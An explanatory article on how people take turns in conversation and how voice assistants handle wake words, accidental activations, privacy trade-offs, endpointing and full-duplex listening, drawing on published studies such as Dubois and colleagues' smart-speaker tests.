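# Human-like turn-taking in conversational AI, and the privacy cost of assistants that speak first

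## How people take turns, and how assistants differ

Conversational AI is software that holds a dialogue with a person in speech or text, including smart speakers such as Amazon's Echo, phone assistants and the voice modes of chatbots. Most voice assistants stay silent until somebody says a wake word such as "Alexa", then take a request, answer it and go quiet again. This routine also limits what the device records. Newer systems depart from it. Some listen while they speak, murmur "mhmm" or interrupt the user. Proactive assistants start a conversation or task that nobody asked for at that moment. These systems raise separate questions about how natural they sound, how much they have to hear and whether people come to trust them too much. All three are easier to follow with some idea of how people manage conversation among themselves.

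### The rules of turn-taking

Turn-taking is how participants in a conversation settle who speaks when. The standard account is Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson's *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), which draws on tape recordings of ordinary talk. The speakers had not fixed the order or length of turns in advance, yet they nearly always spoke one at a time, and overlaps were common but brief. The three sociologists looked for the simplest set of rules that would produce this pattern.

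Speakers, in their account, build turns out of units: a sentence, a clause, a phrase, sometimes a single word. A listener who hears the start of a unit can usually tell roughly what it will take to finish it. The point at which the unit could be complete is a "transition-relevance place", and there the turn may change hands, under rules that apply in order:

1. If the current speaker has selected the next one, for instance by asking someone a question, that person has both the right and the duty to speak.
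2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may carry on.

When the current speaker does carry on, the same rules apply again at the next such place.

The rules also explain why people talk over each other. In one recording, a receptionist asks a caller, "What is your last name Loraine". The question could have ended at "name", so the caller answers there, on top of "Loraine", and the receptionist has to ask again. Rule 2 also causes overlaps, because it gives the turn to whoever starts first. These overlaps are short because they mostly happen where the first speaker was about to stop anyway.

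Silences within one person's turn are about 140 milliseconds longer on average than silences between speakers, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015), a review of four decades of research. This is expected, because other people get the first chance to speak when someone pauses. The length of a silence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has finished, which is a problem for any machine that relies on it.

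### How long people wait

The usual figure for the gap between one speaker and the next is about 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable. The best-known comparison across languages, *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009), timed answers in ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and some spoken by many millions. Speakers of all ten avoided talking over one another and kept silences short. The average for each language fell within about a quarter of a second of the overall mean, which *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives as 208 milliseconds. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at about 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at about 469. Stivers and colleagues suspect that people are so sensitive to tempo that travellers experience these small differences as a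 wholly different style of conversation.

The figures cover only answers to yes/no questions, and the timing counted a nod or an audible breath as the start of an answer, which makes people look quicker. Ten languages also don't establish the full range. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 0.75 seconds between question and answer in conversations in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, though from only 62 exchanges and by a different method. The review *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages with an average gap of just 59 milliseconds.

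Even the slower of these figures is shorter than the time people need to plan speech. People take about 600 milliseconds to begin naming a picture of a familiar object, and about 1,500 to begin a sentence describing a simple scene, such as a boy kicking a ball. If listeners waited for silence before planning a reply, conversation would be full of long pauses. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners predict what is coming. Listeners work out early what the speaker is doing (asking, offering, complaining), start preparing a reply, and hold it back until the speaker's intonation and grammar show that the turn is about to end.

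A quiz experiment gives some direct support to the idea that people start planning a reply before the other person finishes speaking. Volunteers answered spoken questions while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Some questions included the key clue early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?"), while others put it at the end. Signs of speech planning appeared within half a second of the answer becoming available, even when the question had a second or more left.

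In *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, Heldner and Edlund (2010) challenge the idea that turn-taking is so finely timed. In their recordings, fewer than 1% of speaker changes came within 10 milliseconds of having no gap or overlap. More than 40% of the intervals were longer than 200 milliseconds, which they argued was long enough for a listener to react to silence. Levinson and Torreira reply that reacting to silence takes longer than that. Consonants such as "p" and "t" contain short silences, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise that speech has stopped, and choosing between even two prepared replies takes some 350 more. The total is about 550 milliseconds, but 70 to 82% of speaker changes in the same recordings came within 500, so reacting to silence can explain only a minority of turns.

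Corps, Knudsen and Meyer (2022), in *Overrated gaps*, later challenged the measurements themselves. They found that many of the stretches of speech that researchers count as turns in Dutch, German and English transcripts are only one or two words long. These are too short for anyone to plan a full reply to, and speakers were often continuing something they had begun earlier instead of replying. This weakens the inference from average gaps to what happens in the listener's head. It does not affect the quiz result, which does not depend on transcripts.

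Because people expect a quick reply, they read meaning into a slow one. Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, played volunteers short dialogues in which somebody answered an invitation or a request after either 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. A quick "no" set off a brain response typical of unexpected words. A "no" after 1,000 milliseconds did not, presumably because the delay had prepared the listener for a refusal.

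### Backchannels, overlap and interruption

This invented exchange illustrates the remaining terms. Mira and Tom are planning a dinner. "We could ask Sam and Priya for Friday," Mira says, "and…" She pauses to think for most of a second. Tom waits because her sentence is clearly unfinished. "And maybe your sister," Mira continues, and Tom says "mhmm" while she is still talking. "So I'd shop on Thursday and then cook…" "Friday's no good," Tom says over her, "I'm working late." Mira stops. "Saturday?" she asks, and Tom says "sure" a fifth of a second later.

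Researchers call the right to continue a turn "the floor". A silence is a pause if the speaker keeps the floor, as Mira does while she thinks, and a gap if the floor passes to someone else, as it does before Tom's "sure". Overlap is any stretch in which both speak at once. Tom's "mhmm" is a backchannel, a short listener signal that does not claim the turn. "Friday's no good" is an interruption, because Tom claims the turn while Mira is still using it. *Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a successful interruption because Mira yields. It would have been unsuccessful if she had kept talking until Tom gave up.

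Overlap can be measured from a recording, but interruption depends on what the second speaker is trying to do. Some overlaps are neither interruptions nor backchannels. *When Patients Cut In* (2026), which concerns medical voice agents, lists cases where a person starts early because the other seemed to have finished or because the gist was already clear. Only a small share of overlaps are outright contests for the floor. In 38 hours of American telephone calls, Levinson and Torreira found that both parties talked at once only 3.8% of the time. Of the 200 overlaps they examined closely, 73% involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement.

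Speech systems still have trouble telling interruptions from backchannels. *Same Words, Different Actions* (2026) uses Chinese dialogues in which the same words, spoken while a system is talking, are an interruption in one context and a backchannel in another. Three of the four systems tested correctly stopped for many of the interruptions, but kept talking through fewer than 13% of the backchannels.

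An older kind of assistant in Tom's place would wait for a wake word and treat a fixed stretch of silence as the end of a turn. Mira would say the wake word, pause briefly, and begin, "Invite Sam and Priya for Friday, and…" When she stopped for a second to think, the device would start to read back an invitation that leaves out Tom's sister. It would not respond to her "mhmm" or "no, not Friday", because it cannot listen while it speaks. Mira would have to wait for it to finish, say the wake word again, and start over.

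*Is It My Turn Yet?* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an exchange in which Alexa asks a user which historical figure they would like to meet, then interrupts halfway through the answer, "Martin Luther King Junior". Assistants at the time commonly waited for 700 to 1,000 milliseconds of silence before replying. That is too short for a user who has paused to think, though a silence of that length from another person would hint at a "no".

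For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life* (2018), Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues placed an Echo in five homes for a month and collected 883 requests. Users learned to pause between saying "Alexa" and making a request, and their relatives learned to speak during the pause. In one family, the daughter had paused for 1.3 seconds after the wake word when the father asked about the name of the game they wanted, and he finished before the request began. The Echo usually took at least a second to reply. When five seconds of silence followed one request, the daughter remarked that "she" didn't like that. The remark may well have been a joke, but people would interpret a long silence from another person that way.

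### Three design choices

An assistant can depart from this pattern in three ways that are easily confused. *Human-like timing* concerns when the system speaks and when it falls silent in an ongoing conversation. *Initiative* means starting an exchange, or changing its course, without being asked at that moment. *Ambient listening* is the continuous processing of nearby speech that isn't addressed to the device.

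Each can exist without the others. If a user asks a phone for a reminder about some tablets at eight, the phone will speak first, which is initiative, but it needs only a clock and one stored sentence, not conversational timing. If the user starts a voice call with a full-duplex system, which listens and speaks at the same time, it may murmur "mhmm" and stop the instant the user objects, yet never raise a subject of its own. It stops listening when the user hangs up, though during the call it may pick up other people in the room because it keeps listening while it speaks.

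Ambient listening on its own is rarer in commercial products, but Porcheron and colleagues had to build a device that did this for their study. Their Conditional Voice Recorder sat near the Echo and listened all the time, temporarily storing the last minute of sound. When it detected "Alexa", it saved that minute and recorded at least one more. The recorder did not speak, but it captured a good deal of family talk that was not meant for a machine. An ordinary wake-word device is a borderline case because it also checks nearby sound continuously, though only for one word or phrase.

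Initiative needs a further division, because the same spoken sentence can rest on very different amounts of data:

- **Scheduled by the user.** The user has said in advance what the assistant should bring up and when, as with the tablets.
- **Triggered by data the assistant already holds.** The assistant has access to a calendar, say, notices that two appointments clash, and speaks up. It needs no microphone for this, but it does need standing access to the calendar, which may hold details about other people.
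- **Inferred from continuous observation.** The assistant hears someone at dinner say that the milk has run out, and offers to order some. To catch that one remark it has to process the rest of the dinner as well, guests included.

People disagree about how far assistants should go in these directions. Ashwin Paranjape, a researcher whose work Stanford HAI describes, argues that people bring the habits of human talk to voice assistants and get confused when the assistant does not support them. Porcheron and colleagues doubt that using such a device is conversation, and would rather designers worked on clearer requests and responses. Supporters of proactive assistants say that help can come too late if the user must first think to ask for it. Critics worry that people will trust an assistant more than they should if it behaves like a person, and that an assistant that listens for chances to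 help will record people who never agreed to be recorded.

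## Waiting for the wake word as a privacy rule

Waiting for a wake word limits how much sound a device keeps and how much it sends to its maker, but the device still picks up sound from the household all the time it is listening for the word. The limit depends on a small detector that sometimes makes errors.

### From microphone to cloud

Apple has described each step its phones take to detect "Hey Siri", the phrase that wakes the assistant. The microphone samples the sound wave 16,000 times a second. Software turns the samples into frames, each covering about a hundredth of a second, and passes about twenty frames at a time (a fifth of a second) to a small neural network. For each group of frames, the network estimates the probability of about 20 classes of sound, which cover the sounds in "Hey Siri", silence, and all other speech.

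A fifth of a second is too short to hold the whole phrase, so the detector adds up evidence as it goes. It keeps a running score for each position in the phrase and updates it at every frame:

F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here q(i, t) is the network's log score for the sound at position i at time t, s(i) is a penalty for staying on the same sound, and m(i−1) is a penalty for moving on from the previous one. The detector uses whichever option, staying or moving on, gives the better score, so it can handle both slow and fast speakers. The score at the last position is high only if the right sounds arrived in the right order, and the phone reacts if that score crosses a threshold.

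On an iPhone, a low-power processor runs the small network, which has five layers of 32 units each, all the time. When the network's score is high enough, it wakes the main processor, which checks the same sound with a larger network of 192 units per layer. Another test compares the voice with phrases that the owner recorded during set-up. In the design Apple describes, the sound goes to a server only after these checks. A full speech recogniser there can send the phone back to sleep if it recognises the words as something else, such as "Hey Seriously".

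To check the same sound twice, the device has to store it briefly. In a later article, Apple describes a ring buffer, a small store on the device that holds incoming audio. The first detector discards whatever does not seem to contain the phrase. On recent devices, every check runs locally, including one that uses the whole request to estimate whether the user meant it for Siri.

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) broke into a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic. The Echo's detector gives each candidate sound a score between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.57 counts as the wake word. Scores between 0.1 and 0.57 are "near misses", and the Echo uploads nothing for these. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the device is playing music or in a call.

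Once a sound passes the Echo's own wake-word check, a light comes on and the device starts streaming audio to Amazon, beginning about half a second before the wake word. Amazon's servers then run a more powerful check and signal the Echo to stop if they don't find the wake word, but by then it has uploaded at least one or two seconds of audio. Running the second check on the device instead can prevent a mistaken recording from being uploaded at all.

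### What the rule promises

In its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, Amazon promises that by default a device stores and sends no audio unless it detects the wake word or somebody presses a button. Because the promise depends on what the device detects, a recording made after it mistakes "Alex" for "Alexa" doesn't break the promise. Amazon calls this a "false wake", and says that a light or sound signals every recording and that users can play back and delete their recordings.

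Independent tests mostly support the promise. Schönherr and colleagues confirmed that their Echo sent microphone audio only while its light was on. Network traffic patterns suggested the same for the other speakers they examined, except a Xiaomi model, which seemed to upload sounds resembling its wake word without lighting up.

Few owners can break into their own speaker, though, so most have to largely trust the maker. The maker can change the detector remotely. Apple's servers, for example, can send phones new versions of the sound model. The maker also controls what happens to the recordings it receives. Amazon says people review "an extremely small sample" of interactions to help train its systems. Customers can choose not to save voice recordings, but Amazon still keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last interaction in a chat, unless the customer deletes them sooner.

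Even measures against false wakes can produce data about a household. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined held about 50 acoustic "fingerprints", mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products, so that a commercial containing "Alexa" would not set it off. The device periodically reported to Amazon which fingerprints it had matched. The researchers warn that Amazon could use these reports to work out what people watch, though they did not find that it had done so.

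Makers could reduce how much users have to take on trust by letting outsiders check what data an assistant accesses. Huynh and Moreau (2023), in *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?*, modified the open-source assistant Mycroft to keep an audit trail of this data. They used existing technology and open standards, and conclude that leaving such a trail out of commercial assistants is a business decision. An audit trail would, however, be only as reliable as the software that writes it.

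### Three classes of device, and follow-up modes

People often call all these devices "always on". *Always On* (Gray, 2016), a paper for the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, argues that this label lumps together devices with quite different consequences for privacy, and proposes three classes instead.

| Class | When the device records and transmits | Examples from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
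| Manually activated | After somebody presses a button or flips a switch | Samsung TV, Hello Barbie doll |
| Speech-activated | After a wake phrase, for a short time | Amazon Echo, iPhone 6S |
| Always on | All the time, until somebody turns it off | Baby monitors, Nest security camera |

A device with a buffer can be either speech-activated or always on. The Echo overwrites its buffer every few seconds and uses it only to look for the wake word. Gray counts the Kapture wristband as always on because it holds the last 60 seconds of conversation so that the wearer can save a remark after hearing it. In Gray's view, a speech-activated device isn't "listening" before it wakes, because it uses the microphone as just another sensor, like a compass. That is reasonable as long as the detector is right, but if it wakes the device by mistake, the people in the room are in much the same position as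 if the device had been always on for those few seconds.

Follow-up modes fit the wake-word rule less well. Alexa's Follow Up Mode lets a user who has just had an answer make another request without repeating the wake word. Amazon turns the mode on for compatible devices when a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, and leaves it on if the customer returns to the older version. On some Echo Show devices, which have a screen and a camera, users can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word if the camera detects that they are facing the screen.

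A device that listens for follow-up requests falls somewhere between speech-activated and always on. Someone normally has to say the wake word to start the exchange, but for a while afterwards the device has to determine without it whether the next thing it hears is a request. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa can get this wrong, for example when a user asks a question and then turns to speak to someone else in the room. Such errors are likely to record real conversation, because people often discuss an answer they have just heard. Indicators on the device show when the user can skip the wake word and when the device is recording for the cloud.

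### How often speakers wake by accident

The most thorough measurements come from Northeastern University in Boston and Imperial College London. For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of Netflix to seven smart speakers: four Amazon Echo Dots, a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana. The 12 series, which included *The Office* and *Narcos*, provided many voices, over a million words and searchable captions.

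The speakers sat in an insulated cabinet with the sound at about the level of ordinary conversation. A camera filmed the lights that signal an activation, a router recorded network traffic, and the researchers also checked the activity logs that Amazon and Google offer their customers. Whenever a speaker lit up, they searched the captions from 20 seconds before to 20 seconds after for the wake word, and if it wasn't there, they counted the activation as accidental. They played everything twice in each country, then replayed the passages that had triggered accidental activations in the American runs, ten more times for most devices.

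In the American runs, the Invoke woke by accident at 54 different points, a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" at 53, and the HomePod at 51. Echo Dots set to "Alexa" had fewer accidental activations. Dubois and colleagues report the three highest rates as 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 an hour, or roughly one accidental activation for every two and a half hours of television.

Their abstract gives a higher figure, 0.95 an hour, but only for the "Echo" speaker during *Riverdale*. Newspapers had earlier reported up to 19 recordings a day, based on preliminary findings that the published study replaced. At 0.40 an hour, reaching 19 would take nearly 48 hours of television.

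Even 0.40 is a little high for a single viewing, because it is the activations pooled from two runs divided by the hours of one. But the camera may have missed some activations, so the researchers call their results a lower bound.

Most accidental recordings were short. For the HomePod and for second-generation Echo Dots set to "Alexa" or "Computer", half of the accidental activations lasted at least 4 seconds. One in ten lasted at least 10 seconds on the HomePod, 9 seconds on the Google Home Mini and 8 seconds on the speaker set to "Echo". Ten seconds is enough to record a diagnosis or a name. A few activations lasted up to 43 seconds, but each happened in only one run, and the researchers treated them as outliers. Nearly all the activations sent audio to the cloud.

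Some accidental activations came from phrases that sound like the wake word. "I'm sorry" woke Siri, "pickle" woke the speaker set to "Echo", and "nuclear accident" woke the one set to "Computer". Many other triggers bore no clear resemblance to the wake word. Most activations were also inconsistent, with the same passage usually setting off a device in fewer than a quarter of attempts. *Narcos*, with its Spanish dialogue, caused the most activations per word. The researchers infer that people who don't speak English clearly, or who are far from the device, may be at greater risk of accidental recordings.

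The study found no evidence of constant recording or secret wake words. However, four activations captured on camera were missing from the companies' logs, and in three of those cases the network traffic suggested that audio had left the device. The researchers did not think this amounted to a significant risk of hidden recording, but it means the logs may be incomplete.

The tests used television dialogue rather than family conversation, and they were run in 2019 and 2020 on new devices with new accounts, so the rates don't predict how a current speaker will behave in a particular home. The tests do show that ordinary speech could wake every device tested, and that the recordings could include guests who had never accepted a privacy policy.

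### What a lower threshold costs

Detectors also miss real requests, and a maker can reduce misses by accepting more false activations, or the reverse. Suppose a household makes 100 requests in a week, and its speaker also picks up 1,000 bits of talk or television that faintly resemble the wake word. The detector scores 90 of the requests above 0.57, six between 0.43 and 0.57, and four lower. It scores five of the other sounds above 0.57, 15 between 0.43 and 0.57, and the rest lower. The counts are invented, but 0.43 and 0.57 are the Echo's thresholds.

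| Threshold | Missed requests | Accidental activations | Share of activations that are accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 10 | 5 | 5 of 95 (5%) |
| 0.43 | 4 | 20 | 20 of 116 (17%) |

Lowering the threshold saves the household six repetitions but causes 15 more accidental recordings. If each recording lasts four seconds, the total rises from 20 seconds a week to 80. A cloud check that rejected 16 of the 20 recordings would shorten those 16 to a second or two each, but the device would still have sent that audio to the cloud.

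Which setting is better depends on how bad each error is. If a missed request and an accidental recording count equally, the higher threshold is better, with 15 errors against 24. If a missed request counts three times as much, the lower threshold is better, with a weighted total of 32 against 35. A maker has some reason to prefer the lower threshold, because users notice every request that fails and may well not notice a light that comes on for four seconds.

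Better detectors ease the trade-off between missed requests and false alarms. Apple found that its larger network was more accurate across a range of thresholds. It tests for false alarms on thousands of hours of recordings because it is trying to measure rates as low as one a week. Apple also gives users a "second chance" by making the phone more sensitive for a few seconds after a near miss, in case they repeat the phrase. This catches some missed requests without leaving the threshold low all day.

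Another option is to let households adjust how sensitive the speaker is to its wake word. Google added this setting in April 2020, and Dubois and colleagues recommend such controls. They also suggest moving the cloud check onto the speaker, so that audio that fails the check never leaves the device.

### Volume and gaze as extra gates

People rarely need a wake word with each other. They look at the person they are addressing, and they lower their voices when they don't want others to hear. *Listen Only When Spoken To* (Mhaidli et al., 2020) tested whether a smart speaker could use these cues to decide when to turn on its main microphone.

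The researchers built a speaker from a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and connected it to Amazon's Alexa service. For the version controlled by voice volume, they added a second microphone that only measured loudness. The main microphone came on, and the speaker began listening for "Alexa", only when the user spoke up. For the version controlled by gaze, a Microsoft Kinect depth camera tracked which way the user's head was facing, because it could not track eye movements accurately enough. The main microphone was on only while somebody faced the device. Both versions still required the wake word, so the volume or gaze cue was an additional barrier.

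The first experiment tested whether the added controls made the device harder to use. Ten students stood 1.5, 3 or 4.5 metres from the device and said "Alexa, flip a coin" until it responded. They needed about as many attempts with either control as without one, and the differences were not statistically significant. An ordinary Echo Dot did better than every version of the prototype, probably because it has better microphones and software. With only ten people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the gaze control looked slightly worse at the longer distances.

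In the second experiment, 18 people worked in pairs on tasks such as choosing a restaurant. They had to ask the speaker some questions and keep other parts of the discussion private from it. Each pair tried the volume control, the gaze control and an ordinary mute button. The main microphone was off during a median of 90% of private stretches with the gaze control, and 80% with either the volume control or the mute button.

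The button's main weakness is that people have to remember to press it, and the medians don't show this. In four of the nine sessions, the pair never pressed it when they should have. Only the difference between gaze and the button was statistically significant.

Participants did not prefer the control that worked best. On a standard usability scale, the volume control scored 70.5, the button 71.6 and the gaze control 50.8. Twelve of the 18 participants ranked the volume control as the easiest to use, but twelve ranked the button first for privacy, and nobody ranked gaze first. Participants liked being able to see that the button was on. With the gaze control, looking at the device to check whether the microphone was off turned the microphone on, and several participants disliked having a camera pointed at them.

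The study shows that a cue from human conversation can help protect privacy, at least among American students who have been told to keep something private. It does not show that the cues reduce accidental recordings, because these were rare in every condition, including the one with the button. A loud argument or television would also open the volume gate, though the device would then only do what an ordinary smart speaker does all day. The user still has to trust the maker, including about the extra sensor.

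How a designer combines a cue with the wake word matters as much as the cue itself. The prototype narrowed the conditions for recording by requiring a user to both face the device and say "Alexa". The Echo Show widens them by letting a user who faces the screen interrupt without saying the wake word. The Apple Watch is closer to the prototype, since it listens for "Hey Siri" only after the wearer raises a wrist, but Apple chose this design because the watch's battery is small.

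### Why assistants were made to wait

The rule that a device should not record until it detects the wake word is separate from the rule that it should not speak until somebody addresses it. Privacy is a plausible reason for the first rule but a much weaker reason for the second, because a device can deliver a scheduled reminder without using a microphone.

Schönherr and colleagues write that makers use wake words mainly because sending all household speech to the cloud would be too invasive. They add that smart speakers lacked the computing power and storage to analyse everything on the device. But they are outside researchers and do not cite the companies' own deliberations.

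The makers give both privacy and practical reasons for the design. Amazon says it designs Alexa devices "to record as little audio as possible". Apple lists privacy alongside speed, accuracy and power consumption. Both statements date from years after the first products and are partly advertising, so they are better evidence of how the companies defend the design than of why they chose it. In an earlier account of "Hey Siri", Apple stresses the convenience of hands-free use while cooking or driving, and says it used a small detector to save battery, memory and processing power.

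Hardware was a serious limit. On the iPhone 6, "Hey Siri" worked only while the phone was charging, until a low-power processor removed that restriction from the 6S onwards. Just listening for the wake word took up about half of the first Echo's processor time, so a speaker like that could not interpret a household's whole conversation by itself. The maker had to choose between streaming everything and waiting for a signal, and privacy was a strong argument against streaming.

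But a button would have been a better choice if privacy had been the overriding aim. Gray points out that a wake phrase lets people who cannot press a button use the device. The wake word gives up some privacy for convenience, and limited hardware helped determine how much.

The evidence on assistants that speak first is mostly about annoyance and missing features. Consumerist's *Amazon's Alexa May Get The Ability To Talk Without Being Spoken To* (2016) compared the Echo to a well-behaved child. The danger it reported was that Alexa might interrupt a conversation or a quiet moment in a film.

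When Amazon announced notifications, it said that customers often asked for Alexa to be more proactive. Amazon was only then preparing the tools other companies needed to send alerts through the device, which suggests that the earlier silence was partly a gap in the product. Marketing Dive reported that customers would have to opt in, and that a chime and a green light would signal a new message. This was a cautious start if the worry was about bothering people, and that worry had some basis. A columnist for Digital Trends later complained that Alexa followed simple commands with "by the way" and a suggestion nobody had asked for.

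Privacy becomes a stronger reason for silence when an assistant has to observe people to find something to say. *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* (2020) found that privacy mattered to participants in its user study, but left open whether they would accept cameras as well as microphones in return for a good proactive assistant.

Public statements and press reports cannot establish the designers' reasons, but they fit a mixed explanation better than one based purely on privacy. Privacy and weak hardware both favoured the wake word, while the rule against speaking first had more to do with the fear of irritating customers and with features that did not yet exist. The two rules are also now separate in practice. Alexa's Hunches feature can offer suggestions aloud, based on the state of smart-home devices, past interactions and signals such as the user's location. Amazon enables it by default,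 on devices that by default still wait for the wake word before they record.

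## How an assistant decides that it is its turn

After a wake word or button tap opens a session, the software has to work out when the user has finished speaking, which engineers call endpointing. The oldest method waits for a silence. A newer one continuously predicts who will speak next, and the newest uses the model that generates the assistant's speech to determine when to speak. Each method brings the timing closer to that of human conversation, but the newest also means that the speech-generating model processes everything the microphone picks up during the session.

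### Waiting for silence

The simplest method uses a voice activity detector, a component that labels sound as speech or not speech. When the detector has found no speech for a set time, the system treats the user's turn as over and begins a reply. *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection* (Inoue, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual wait at around one second.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes two earlier ChatGPT voice modes. In the original, one model transcribed the user's speech, a second wrote an answer and a third read it aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound in a single model and replied faster. It still waited for silence before speaking, so a brief pause or a background noise could make it start too soon.

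The designer has to choose how long a silence must last before the system speaks, balancing the risk of interrupting against the delay before each reply. Suppose, for illustration, that 8% of a speaker's pauses within a turn last longer than 700 milliseconds and 3% last longer than 1,000, and that pause lengths are independent. If a share p of pauses exceeds the threshold, the chance that the system interrupts at least once during a turn with n pauses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

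| Silence threshold | Share of pauses that exceed it | Chance of cutting in, turn with 2 pauses | Chance of cutting in, turn with 10 pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 ms | 8% | 15% | 57% |
| 1,000 ms | 3% | 6% | 26% |

The longer threshold more than halves the risk, but it adds 300 milliseconds to every reply, even after a plain "yes". Reducing the risk for the ten-pause turn to 5% would require a threshold that only about one pause in 200 exceeds. The assistant would then be slow to answer everyone, and people tend to interpret a slow answer as reluctance.

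### Speakers who pause for longer

A single threshold works worst for people who pause most. If 20% of someone's pauses last longer than a second, the one-second system will interrupt 89% of their turns that contain ten pauses. Stuttering, which affects about 1% of the world's population, can cause such pauses. Some people who stutter have "blocks", in which their speech stops for a while even though they know what comes next.

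In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, a 2023 study at Apple, Lea, Huang and colleagues write that developers tune endpointers to respond as fast as possible, and largely on speech from people who do not stutter. The team surveyed 61 people who stutter and collected voice commands and dictation from 91. A consumer speech recogniser cut off more than 20% of the utterances of people with moderate or severe stuttering. Retuning the endpointer reduced these cut-offs by 79.1%. With further changes to the recogniser, the share of words it got wrong for these speakers fell from 25.4% to 9.9%.

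Much of the trouble came from a setting that suited other people and that the makers could have changed. Three years later, *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) still lists endpointing as a known disadvantage for people who stutter. *Cripping AI* (2026), which draws on work at a nonprofit for people who stutter, reports that speech systems often cut them off. It also quotes Christopher Constantino, a speech therapist who stutters, as saying that pauses and silences "carry semantic weight". Some speakers pause on purpose, and an endpointer that measures only the length of a silence cannot distinguish those pauses from the end of a turn.

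*Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) cites research on dementia in which assistants often started talking when users paused briefly in mid-sentence, which frustrated the users.

### Predicting who will speak next

Voice activity projection is designed to anticipate the end of a turn, as people do. The model takes in up to the last 20 seconds of a conversation, with each speaker on a separate channel, and predicts 50 times a second who will be speaking during the next two seconds.

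It divides those two seconds into four slots: 0–200 milliseconds from now, 200–600, 600–1,200 and 1,200–2,000. In each slot, each person is either speaking (1) or not (0). Two people and four slots give eight yes/no values, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. The model assigns a probability to every one of them. These three patterns, invented for illustration, show what the slots can express:

| What is about to happen | Current speaker | Listener |
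|---|---|---|
| The speaker finishes and the listener replies | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| The speaker pauses, then goes on | 1 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| The listener murmurs "mhmm" | 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 |

Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the next two seconds of the recording contain the pattern the model has to predict. If y is that pattern, the model's error at that moment is −log p(y), which is large when the model gave y a low probability. Training reduces the average error over many hours of talk.

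A developer can add up each person's predicted chances of speaking in the first two slots to estimate who will probably be talking within 600 milliseconds, and do the same for the last two slots. If the listener's total is high for the first two slots and low for the last two, a backchannel is more likely than a full turn. An assistant can start preparing a reply before the user stops speaking, as people do.

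Inoue and colleagues tested whether turn-taking cues carry over between languages. They trained models on about 92 hours of conversation in each of three languages: English, Mandarin and Japanese. For silences longer than a quarter of a second, they had each model predict, 50 milliseconds into the silence, who would speak next. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training language | English test | Mandarin test | Japanese test |
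|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.6% | 68.6% | 59.4% |
| Mandarin | 65.3% | 84.5% | 59.7% |
| Japanese | 64.5% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| All three | 77.2% | 84.6% | 76.5% |

A model trained only on English, Mandarin or Japanese does badly on the other two languages, while a model trained on all three roughly matches each single-language model on its own language. The cues also differ by language. Flattening the pitch of the recordings lowered accuracy by about two points in Mandarin and Japanese but hardly changed it in English.

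Some of the gap may come from the type of conversation rather than the language, since a model learns the turn-taking patterns of both from its training recordings. The English and Mandarin recordings were telephone calls, whereas the Japanese ones were simulated consultations with a travel agent, in which one person often held the turn for a long time.

The standard version also assumes exactly two speakers. *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) was the first work to extend the method to three, though many family conversations include more.

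### Models that listen while they speak

A full-duplex system needs no separate component to detect that the user has finished. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually explicit account of one such system. Every 80 milliseconds, the model takes in the newest slice of the user's audio and produces one small unit of output, either a piece of a word or a timing mark. While the system is silent, it can only stay silent or start its turn. While it is speaking, it can produce more of a word, pause or end its turn. A second component turns the text into sound.

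The system has to keep processing audio in 80-millisecond slices even when nobody is talking, or it could not detect an interruption or murmur "mhmm". It must also process each slice within 80 milliseconds, or the delay would grow as the conversation went on.

Other full-duplex models are harder to inspect. Moshi, an open model from 2024, generates speech and silence as one continuous stream of sound, with no separate decision about when to speak that an engineer could examine or restrict. Its developers trained it on seven million hours of audio. Chen and colleagues instead froze an existing model's weights and trained small additions to it in about 30 hours on a single accelerator chip, so small developers may soon be able to build models that converse this way.

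The AI company Thinking Machines previewed a much larger system in May 2026. The company's *Interaction Models* describes a design based on "micro-turns", in which the model takes in 200 milliseconds of input, produces 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats. The blogger Goedecke points out that a language model cannot read and write at the same time, but it can switch between the two so quickly that the user hears no alternation. While the user is talking, the model outputs mostly silence.

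Any mix of sound, video and text can enter the model, and speech and text come out. The model itself settles whether the user is thinking, correcting a mistake or inviting an answer. It also keeps track of elapsed time, because stretches of silence are part of its input. (The company separately tested speech that nothing in the conversation had just prompted, which is a matter of initiative.)

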